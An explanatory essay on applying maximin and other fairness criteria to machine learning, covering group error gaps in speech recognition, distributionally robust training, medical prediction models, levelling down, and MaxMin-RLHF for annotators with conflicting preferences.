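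A speech recogniser can perform equally for different groups and still perform poorly. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' recognisers on English speakers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. IBM's system got 21% of words wrong for both Black and white speakers, while Amazon's got 9% wrong for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. On those two groups alone, a rule of equality favours IBM's system, while the difference principle favours Amazon's, which makes less than half as many errors for Black speakers. When the study's other two groups, Chicanx and Yakama speakers, are included, both rules favour Amazon's system, which has the smallest gap between groups, at 6 points, and the lowest error rate for its worst-served group, at 13%.

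Danish speech recognition has changed since Jørgensen and Søgaard wrote. The publicly funded CoRal project has recorded speakers from all over Denmark, and the Alexandra Institute's *Speech technology* page especially invites women, elderly people and people with an accent or dialect to take part. These are word error rates on read-aloud speech from the CoRal project's *Røst-wav2vec2-2B-v2*:

| | OpenAI's general Whisper model | CoRal's Whisper model | CoRal's small wav2vec2 model | CoRal's large wav2vec2 model |
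|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 24.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 12.9% |
| Over 50 | 30.0% | 11.3% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| Copenhagen dialect | 16.8% | 5.9% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| South Jutland dialect | 44.3% | 17.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| All speakers | 28.3% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% |

CoRal's Whisper model makes far fewer errors than OpenAI's for every group in the table. The gap in error rates between the South Jutland and Copenhagen dialects falls from 27.5 points to 11.6, but the ratio rises from 2.6 to 3.0. An egalitarian who compares ratios would have to call this a change for the worse, even though the error rate for South Jutland speakers fell by nearly 27 points.

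Of the two wav2vec2 models, which use a different design, the large one is slightly better overall and clearly better for Copenhagen, but its error for South Jutland is 4.2 points higher than the smaller model's. The better average hides this loss, which counts against the large model whether it is judged by South Jutland's error or by the gap between the two dialects. However, each dialect's figure probably rests on only a few speakers, since even the newest version of the CoRal project's read-aloud test set has just 35.

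Diverse speech was also hard to collect. According to the Alexandra Institute's *Danish Conversational and Read-aloud Speech Dataset* (2026), young people and people with accents were especially difficult to recruit. People under 25 supply only about 6% of the newest read-aloud training speech, the reverse of the problem that Jørgensen and Søgaard described.

### How a badly served group shrinks

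Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had already worked out the drop-out argument mathematically. In their model, the number of users in group B changes like this:

```
N_B(next period)  =  N_B(now) · ν( R_B(θ) )  +  b_B
```

Here N_B is the number of users in B, R_B(θ) is the group's error under the current model, and b_B is the number of new users. The function ν gives the share of existing users who stay, which falls as the error rises. After each period, the company retrains the model on whoever is left.

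Suppose a recogniser has one setting, x, which runs from 0 (ideal for group A's accent) to 1 (ideal for B's). The error is x² for A and (1 − x)² for B. The share of users who stay is one minus the error, and 100 new people join each group every period. Average-loss training then sets x equal to B's share of the users, with these results:

| Period | Users in A | Users in B | Error for A | Error for B |
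|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16% | 36% |
| 2 | 604 | 356 | 14% | 40% |
| 3 | 621 | 315 | 11% | 44% |
| 4 | 651 | 276 | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 693 | 240 | 7% | 55% |
| 6 | 747 | 208 | 5% | 61% |

B loses almost half its users in five steps, although as many new people join B as join A. Under the maximin objective, x would be one half in every period and both errors would be 25%. B would stay at 400 users, while A would fall to 447 by period 6. The company would then have 847 users, compared with 955 under average-loss training, so it would have no reason to switch if it counted only total users.

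Average-loss training can drive out one group of users even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that at first served two groups of the same size about equally well. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and training then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group was left.

A's error doesn't appear in the equation for B, because in this model people leave when the recogniser works badly for them, not when it works better for someone else. The gap matters only indirectly. When A is served well, it keeps more of its users, which lowers B's share of the data, and training on average loss then gives less weight to B. This harms B in absolute terms, because the recogniser will serve it worse in future. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore aim to minimise the largest error for any group in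 any period, regardless of the gap between groups.

Closing the gap could speed up the drop-out. If the company gave both groups an error of 40% in period 1, the gap would be zero, but B would keep only 60% of its users, compared with 64% in the table. The drop-out argument supports equality for its own sake only if people leave because others are better served, and this model assumes they don't.

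### Protecting groups without knowing who belongs to them

A company often doesn't know its users' accents, so it can't calculate each group's loss or adjust the groups' weights directly. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues requires only the minimum size of a group. Suppose there are 100 recordings and every group supplies at least 20 of them. The average loss on the 20 worst recordings must be at least as high as that of any group, whoever its members are. Lowering the average for the worst 20 therefore lowers the upper limit on every group's average loss.

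Their own objective is a smoother version of this idea:

```
choose θ and η to minimise   C · √( average of [ max(loss − η, 0) ]² )  +  η
```

Recordings with a loss below the cut-off η, which the model already handles well enough, do not count. Each of the rest counts by the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds η. Protecting smaller groups requires a larger constant C. The whole expression is an upper limit on the error of every group above the minimum size.

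If that limit is low enough, every group keeps enough users to stay above the minimum size, and the protection carries over to the next period. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that a developer can hardly verify this condition. The protection also requires each group to make up more than the minimum share of new users. It therefore does not cover the original Danish case, because the company recorded only people in their twenties, and reweighting their recordings could not show how badly the model served a pensioner.

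The limit can also be much higher than any group's actual error. If a well-served group includes a few people with very high losses, the method may target their losses instead of those of the group with the highest average error.

### A test with text prediction

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They used simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained one ordinary and one robust model on each of five mixes of the tweets, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the mix.

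They then asked online workers to retype ten tweets using an on-screen keyboard with one model's suggestions. For each model, 50 workers retyped African-American tweets and 50 retyped the others, making 1,000 responses. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to estimate ν and simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

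For the minority group, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell only slightly for the majority. If 100 people join every period, raising retention from 70% to 85% doubles a group's eventual size, from about 333 users to 667.

However, nobody in the experiment left a service. The workers were also copying other people's tweets, so their answers may not reflect how speakers of each dialect would feel about suggestions for their own writing. Their comments suggest they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss was only a rough measure of what people wanted.

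### When the worst-off are bad labels

When the data has no group labels, a robust method treats a high loss as a sign of disadvantage. But a recording with the wrong transcript also has a high loss, and a good recogniser should not reproduce that transcript. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and still ignore such outliers.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed that the problem occurs in real data. On the COMPAS arrest records, robust training was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, out of 5,049, robust training became stable and accurate. Some of the removed examples may have been correct records of people who were hard to predict. A second test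 is more convincing because the errors were known. They flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which badly damaged robust training but hardly affected ordinary training.

Their remedy is to ignore a fixed share of the examples with the highest losses and apply robust training to the rest. That share is hard to choose. Suppose that, of 1,000 recordings, the 50 with wrong transcripts have the highest losses and the 100 from speakers whose accent the system recognizes poorly have the next highest. Ignoring 5% of the recordings removes exactly the wrong transcripts, but ignoring 10% also removes half the recordings from the speakers the method is supposed to protect.

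Other remedies use a second clue to distinguish bad labels from badly served people:

- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) lets the adversary give extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe. No simple rule picks out random mistakes, but the method may also miss a disadvantaged group that is hard to describe.
- *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from neglected groups have consistently high ones. Its tests used random label errors. Transcribers who regularly mishear a dialect would make consistent errors, which this clue might not detect.
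- *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully checked set of examples with group labels to decide how much the other examples should count. It gives mislabelled minority examples almost no weight, but the developer has to know which groups to label.

Knowing everyone's group doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), one of two large groups had 20% of its labels flipped, and group DRO ended up training only on that group and neglected a small group with correct labels.

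Speech recognition has a similar problem even when the transcripts are correct. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on several languages at once, treating each language as a group. The usual loss for their type of model tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best.

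They corrected this by calculating each language's loss on about the same total length of audio, and by changing how the adversary updates the weights:

```
λ_g  ←  λ_g · exp( η · L_g / (λ_g + α) )      then rescale the weights to add up to one
```

L_g is the loss for language g, η is now the adversary's step size, and α controls how much the current weight matters. Dividing by the current weight slows the growth of weights that are already large. With α at 0.1, a language with a weight of 0.1 gets an exponent three times as large as one with a weight of 0.5 and the same loss.

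Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on five sets of languages. Recognition of the worst-served language improved in all five, with its error falling by up to 47.1%. Average error also fell, by up to 32.9%, so helping the worst-served language didn't require making the recogniser worse overall.

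## Disease prediction across patient groups

Maximin training has a weaker record in medicine than in speech recognition. In two large comparisons from 2022, one on hospital records and one on chest X-rays, it rarely improved predictions for the patients a model served worst. Results from newer studies are more mixed, but they don't clearly overturn that finding.

### Hospital records and chest X-rays

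In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used three databases. The largest covers 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. Models predicted at admission which patients would die in hospital, stay at least a week or return within 30 days. The other two databases cover 21,139 and 30,680 intensive-care patients, and for these the models used the first 48 hours of data to predict deaths. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

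The researchers compared ordinary training with four alternatives: training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing the model settings that gave the best result for the worst-performing group, and using five versions of group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Besides the loss, they measured *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies, and *AUC*, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

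No alternative beat ordinary training for any group, with a few exceptions that mostly concerned calibration. For example, equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford data, and group DRO did the same for patients aged 75 and over.

Some real improvements may have gone unnoticed. Only about 170 Stanford patients under 30 died, and about 43 of those deaths were in the test data. The AUC for this group was 0.73, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues also grouped patients by one characteristic at a time, which could hide poor predictions for, say, older Black women. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* suggests that badly drawn groups may be one reason such methods often fail.

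*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives, using about 376,000 X-ray images from Boston and 223,000 from Stanford. The study trained models to detect fractures, collapsed lungs or the absence of any disease, and grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Equal sampling sometimes beat ordinary training, but no method, including group DRO, did significantly better than equal sampling for the worst-served group.

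Four of the nine methods were designed to give every group the same rates of missed and false diagnoses. In three of them, Zhang and colleagues could adjust how strongly the method penalised differences. A strong penalty closed the gaps, but only by making predictions worse for every group.

These results seem to conflict with Martinez and colleagues' intensive-care test, in which the maximin model was far more accurate for the worst-served group. But that test grouped patients by whether they survived. A model can become more accurate for those who died simply by predicting death more often. That doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Maximin training may therefore change which mistakes a model makes without making it better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

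### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested six strategies on a third collection of chest X-rays. As in earlier comparisons, the best strategies did about as well as the unmodified model for the worst-served group. Delzer and Bender expected larger gains from group DRO because of its reputation, although it matched or slightly beat newer methods on two sets of medical images.

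Group DRO did better in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which used CT scans from several hospitals. It raised the average F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.804 to 0.835. The best version included a penalty that keeps the groups' weights close to equal. But a slightly weaker penalty lowered the score to 0.726, so some of the gain may come from lucky tuning. The model also kept failing at one hospital, probably because its scans were unlike any in the training data.

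In *FAST-CAD* (2025), a study of stroke diagnosis, group DRO reduced the gap between groups from 12.8% to 2.3% during training, and the worst group's loss fell too. But losses fall during almost any successful training, so these figures don't show that the worst-served patients did better than they would have under ordinary training.

### Equality by missing more cancers

Making every group worse off to close a gap, as some methods did on chest X-rays, is a common problem. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose that 800 white patients and 200 Black patients will develop the disease:

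| | Cancers missed, white patients | Cancers missed, Black patients | Total missed | Gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 | 20 points |
| More Black patients rated high risk | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 120 | 10 points |
| Fewer white patients rated high risk as well | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 200 | 0 points |

The first change finds 20 more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. If finding more cancers among Black patients would mean scanning an unacceptable number of healthy people, the developer can still close the remaining gap by rating some white patients low risk. The system then misses 80 more cancers and no Black patient benefits, yet it is the fairest of the three systems if fairness is measured by the gap.

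Developers rarely do this on purpose. A requirement that two groups have equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so the software picks the one that reduces accuracy least. This usually means changing the least confident predictions in both groups, which raises the rate for one and lowers it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. Developers often report only the gap between the groups, which hides who was made worse off and whether that was necessary to help the other group.

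Levelling down can sometimes be defended as a protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a county in Oregon that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. They suggest that a developer might likewise lower a model's accuracy for the better-served group to force improvements for the other. In cancer screening, though, the lower accuracy would harm patients who had no part in the dispute, so delaying the model's release would be safer.

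Their own proposal is a *minimum rate constraint*. The developer sets a minimum, such as finding 80% of cancers in every group, and maximises average accuracy while meeting it. In the example, the first change already meets the minimum, so there is no reason to make the second. The hospital still has to justify choosing 80%, and Rawls saw the same difficulty in rules that maximise an average subject to a minimum.

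### How maximin can still level down

Missing more cancers in white patients doesn't improve the maximin objective, because the highest miss rate is 20% either way. The simplest form of the critique therefore doesn't apply to maximin. But maximin doesn't penalise the change either, so ruling it out requires a tie-break such as leximin.

Applying the difference principle also requires a measure of error that includes false alarms, since a system that rates everyone high risk misses no cancers. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* minimises the highest rate of missed admissions in any subgroup, but also counts overall accuracy, because unnecessary admissions crowd the hospital and harm waiting patients. False alarms can also harm the flagged patients. In an example from *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy,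 2022), a positive prediction leads to preventive treatment with such severe side effects that the treatment helps only patients who would otherwise have become ill.

Even with a sensible objective, training may not find the best model, or may find one that does worse on new patients. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped the Stanford patients by age, group DRO made predictions of hospital deaths worse for younger patients. The only gain was slightly better calibration for the oldest, so judged by loss or AUC, the result was levelling down.

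The choice of metric may have contributed. The last column of this table gives the loss of a model that knows nothing except each age group's death rate, calculated from the rates Pfohl and colleagues report:

| Age | Died in hospital | AUC, ordinary training | Loss from knowing only the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.7% | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 30–44 | 0.6% | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 75–89 | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.17 |

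The oldest patients have a high loss mainly because more of them die, so an adversary guided by the loss gives them most of the weight. By AUC, the model does just as badly on the youngest. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the loss in the last column, which compares each group's absolute gain over a simple baseline. When they grouped patients by age, this version of group DRO did the least harm of the five, and one that set the weights by AUC did the most, so a more meaningful metric doesn't guarantee better training.

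Which patients are worst off can also depend on the metric. Zhang and colleagues found much lower AUCs for older patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the lowest F1 among patients under 40 in all three X-ray collections it tested, and attributed this to their small share of the data. But F1 also tends to be lower where disease is rarer, as it usually is in younger patients.

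Group DRO can't always train on the metric that matters, because it needs a loss that it can average over patients. Models that outline the heart in MRI scans are often judged by how much their outlines overlap with the correct ones, calculated over a whole group or batch of scans. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) therefore trained group DRO on a different loss from the one it used for other methods. As a result, the group with the highest loss may not be the one with the worst outlines.

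Attempts to protect the average can also fail. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models* groups patients by race and adds the whole cohort as an extra group to preserve overall accuracy. But the whole cohort's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The extra group may affect training, but it doesn't change which model is best under the maximin objective.

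### Why a model serves some patients worse

Reweighting often fails because it addresses only some of the reasons why predictions differ between groups. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a group's average squared error into three parts:

```
error  =  (systematic error)²  +  variance  +  irreducible error
```

Systematic error is how far the model's predictions are, on average, from the best possible ones. It can arise because one simple model can't fit two different groups. Variance is the error that comes from training on one limited sample rather than another. A group's share of the training data can affect both, but not the irreducible error, which depends on what the doctors measured.

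The table applies this to four common causes of poor predictions:

| Cause | Reweighting | More data of the same kind | Better instruments or tests | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Helps if the model neglects the group | Helps most | Little effect | Usually harmful |
| Noisier measurement | Little effect | Helps only up to a limit | Helps most | Helps only with a consistent distortion |
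| Biased diagnoses | Can reinforce the bias | Repeats the bias | Helps if it corrects the diagnoses | Repeats the bias |
| Harder disease presentation | Little effect | Helps only up to a limit | Helps if it records what is missing | Helps if the same signs mean different things |

When a patient group has too few cases, reweighting increases their influence on the model, but a flexible model may just memorise them. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* adds synthetic records to balance the groups. These may make training more stable, but they contain no new observations of patients. Collecting real cases is more reliable, although they don't always have to come from the underserved group. In a study of Alzheimer's disease by some of the same researchers, replacing some men's brain scans with women's slightly improved predictions for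 both sexes. This may be because the women's scans were less noisy and the same signs of disease applied to both.

A model can do worse on one group because that group's measurements are noisier. Petersen and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in women than in men even when it had trained only on women. Breast tissue covers part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, which may explain the difference. Giving women's X-rays more weight in training can't recover what the images don't show. A separate model for one group can correct for an instrument that always reads three points too high for that group, but not for random error in its readings. Sometimes the measurement is missing altogether. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to groups of patients who had different sets of tests. If the model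 does badly on one of those groups because its patients haven't had a blood test, ordering the test may help them more than any change in weights.

**Biased diagnoses.** Errors in the recorded diagnoses affect both the training and the evaluation of a model. A program assigned the diagnoses in the Boston X-ray data by reading doctors' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had marked as free of disease and found that only 64.1% were. The program did worst for patients over 80, perhaps partly because fewer of them are healthy, which makes a "healthy" label more likely to be wrong. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about equally often for most groups and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of its model's gaps between groups, although radiologists can also agree on a wrong diagnosis.

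Errors in recorded diagnoses can make maximin help the wrong group. Suppose a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, but a random 20% of A's recorded diagnoses are wrong. A's measured accuracy is then 74%, so A looks worse off than B. The direct remedy is to make the recorded diagnoses more accurate. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of skin disease in which additional training on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

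A disease can be harder to recognise in one group because the records lack important information. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, and hormone levels, which matter for many diagnoses, vary more in women. Recording the missing information would help. If the same signs instead point to different diseases in different groups, the model needs the patient's group as an input, or each group needs its own model.

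Training a separate model for a group removes the error that comes from sharing one, but leaves less data to learn from. Suppose that sharing a model adds 0.02 to a small group's error, while training on its own n patients adds 20/n. A separate model is then worse with 400 patients, where it adds 0.05, but better with 4,000, where it adds 0.005. In the 2022 comparisons, separate models rarely helped, although they did improve calibration for Stanford patients under 45. One likely reason is that a flexible model can often recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and so can treat men and women differently without being trained separately on each. A hospital can use separate models only for the groups that do better with them.

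### When better data are an option

As with hospital A's old scanner, the difference principle applies to decisions about data and equipment as well as to the choice of model. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in younger patients and 70% in older ones, and the hospital can afford one of these measures:

| Measure | Found, younger patients | Found, older patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the existing data | 86% | 71% | 15 points |
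| Collect more X-rays | 91% | 73% | 18 points |
| Correct the recorded diagnoses | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Replace X-rays with CT scans | 99% | 82% | 17 points |

If false alarms and other costs are the same, the difference principle requires the CT scans, because they do the most for older patients. Correcting the diagnoses would leave a smaller gap, but older patients would be worse off than with the scans. If the hospital can't afford any of the last three, the principle favours reweighting, even though younger patients lose four points and older patients gain one. If reweighting didn't help older patients at all, leximin would keep the original model.

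Petersen and colleagues aim for equal performance across patient groups by improving it for the worst-served groups rather than lowering it for the others. A Rawlsian would support most of the same measures but wouldn't insist that performance end up equal.

A hospital often doesn't know why its model does badly for a group, and Petersen and colleagues consider finding the cause an open problem. One test they recommend is tracking the group's error as the developer adds more of its cases to the training data. If the error is still falling, more cases should help. If it has levelled off, the hospital probably needs better measurements or a different model. The test is only reliable if the diagnoses are correct, so it makes sense to have specialists check a sample first.

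## A language model trained on conflicting preferences

Different people want different things from a chatbot, so when they judge its answers, there may be no correct judgment to record. More accurate data can't remove this conflict the way it can correct a wrong cancer diagnosis, where the patient either has cancer or doesn't.

Developers usually tune chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model* to their choices, which gives each answer y a score r(y) such that

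```
chance that an annotator prefers y to z  =  1 / ( 1 + exp( −[ r(y) − r(z) ] ) )
```

The language model then learns to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

A single reward model weights people's choices by the number of comparisons they supply. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and prefers a brief answer to a detailed one 80% of the time, while group B supplies 10% and prefers the brief answer only 10% of the time. Overall, the brief answer wins 73% of comparisons, so its reward is about 1.0 higher, although B's choices alone would make it 2.2 lower. In the ideal solution, the next stage of training multiplies the odds of the brief answer by exp(1.0/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, even odds become about 20,000 to 1, and B almost never gets a detailed answer.

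However, a single reward doesn't always follow the majority. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), such a reward generally ranks answers like a Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. If 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then Y wins, although most annotators prefer X. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) criticise RLHF for failing to respect majority preferences in this way.

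### How MaxMin-RLHF works

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group of annotators. The developer sets the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

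The language model then trains on the maximin objective:

```
choose the model π to maximise   min over u of  F_u(π)   −   β · D(π, original model)
```

F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to π's answers, and D measures how far π has moved from the original model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. This is the usual game between a learner and an adversary, except that the adversary immediately puts all its weight on the worst-off group.

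Suppose a developer has three candidate models, or *policies*. Group A, which has 90% of users, likes brief answers, and group B, which has the other 10%, likes detailed ones. One policy, called Layered, gives a brief answer followed by an explanation.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Layered | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |
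| Thorough | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3 |

Maximizing the average selects Brief, while maximin selects Layered. For every ten users, Layered lowers the total score of the nine members of A by 18 points compared with Brief and raises the score of the one member of B by 3. Randomly choosing Layered five times in seven and Thorough twice would raise the minimum further, giving both groups an average of 5.9. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) tested mixtures of existing chatbots on data from public leaderboards. The mixtures raised the worst-served group's win rate, with a modest loss for the best-served groups.

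Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. A model trained on a single reward can't serve a group with distinctive preferences as well as a model trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences diverge from everyone else's and as its share of the annotators falls. The last step of the proof drops a square, so the exact formula is doubtful, but the direction of both effects is plausible.

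If two groups want opposite answers, no single policy can be best for both, whichever rule selects it. Maximin only changes how far the policy falls short for each group, so the result doesn't show that maximin avoids the problem.

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In their data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The model wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the groups' preferences hardly conflicted.

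A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with 30 users from each group for training. The algorithm sorted all of them into the correct groups after four rounds. When users who wanted answers for schoolchildren outnumbered those who wanted answers for PhD students by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

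GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. These are the win rates in per cent:

| | For children | For PhD students | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

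MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal numbers from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its advantage is between one and eight points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The consistency across six groups is encouraging, but the table can't show how well the method protects a small minority.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested that directly. In their film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In a second task, on school mathematics, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. Their method also aims for maximin, but it learns features of good answers from all annotators and uses each group's data only to decide how much those features matter to that group. The table gives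 the minority's average score under each method.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training with the true rewards instead of learned ones gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from poor estimates of the minority's preferences, not from the maximin objective. Shared features help when data are scarce, but on mathematics MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared features obscured a real difference between the groups.

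A developer could also collect more feedback from the minority. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies maximin and softer rules to deciding whose feedback to buy with a limited budget.

### Training without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making it more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. The adapted version minimises the highest group loss and gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high so far. The prompt also names the group, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups. The groups then compete for the model's limited capacity but don't have to share an answer.

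Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B, another small model, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss for the worst-served country, raised the accuracy there, and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries the model served worst at the start, apparently Egypt and Japan, had more data than India or China, so scarce data was probably not the cause. However, the test counted each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so a view held by 45% of Egyptians could count as rejected even if the model scored well for Egypt. The researchers expect little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

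Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) object in *APPA* that maximin training ignores every group except the worst-off in each update. They treat countries or US demographic groups as clients in federated learning and give every group some weight. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

On most of the tests, even the worst-served group scored higher under these adaptive weights than under a rule that used only the minimum. One exception was a test of ranking survey answers for US groups. The worst-served group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under adaptive weights, but the average was much lower under the minimum rule (0.434 against 0.499).

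Training has failed when a rule that aims for the highest minimum produces a lower one, as happened with Carey and Wu's hospitals. Srewa and colleagues seem to take the minimum separately for each answer, which is one possible cause. This protects the group that likes a particular answer least, which may not be the group with the lowest average. *MPO* (2025) also describes MaxMin-RLHF as computationally demanding and unstable to train, and instead combines policies after training them separately.

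*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires the reward model to be about equally accurate for every group. Like other rules based on the gap between groups, this one permits levelling down.

### Can we compare two groups' rewards?

Maximin requires the developer to know which group is worst off, and annotators' comparisons don't supply that information. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 for two answers fit a user's choices as well as rewards of 50 and 0, because the formula for those choices contains only the difference between the two rewards.

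A developer can therefore add any number to all of B's rewards without changing a single predicted choice. In the example with three policies, this is enough to make maximin select any of them:

| Added to B's rewards | Lowest reward, Brief | Lowest reward, Layered | Lowest reward, Thorough | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Layered |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | Brief |
| −4 | −2 | 1 | 3 | Thorough |

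Brief has the highest average every time, because the addition changes every policy's average by the same amount. Rawls thought his principle had the advantage of not requiring anyone to add up different people's gains and losses. That advantage disappears with learned rewards, because the data contain some information about the size of gains but none about who has less.

Even the size of a gain is hard to interpret. If a group chooses one answer over another 99% of the time, the reward difference is 4.6, and at 73% it is 1.0. The difference measures how consistently the group chooses, not how much the answer matters to its members. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group under maximin is the one whose rewards distinguish least between answers. This can't hold on every scale, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward but not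 how well its rewards distinguish between answers. Where it holds, a group could count as worst off because its members disagree with one another or don't much care.

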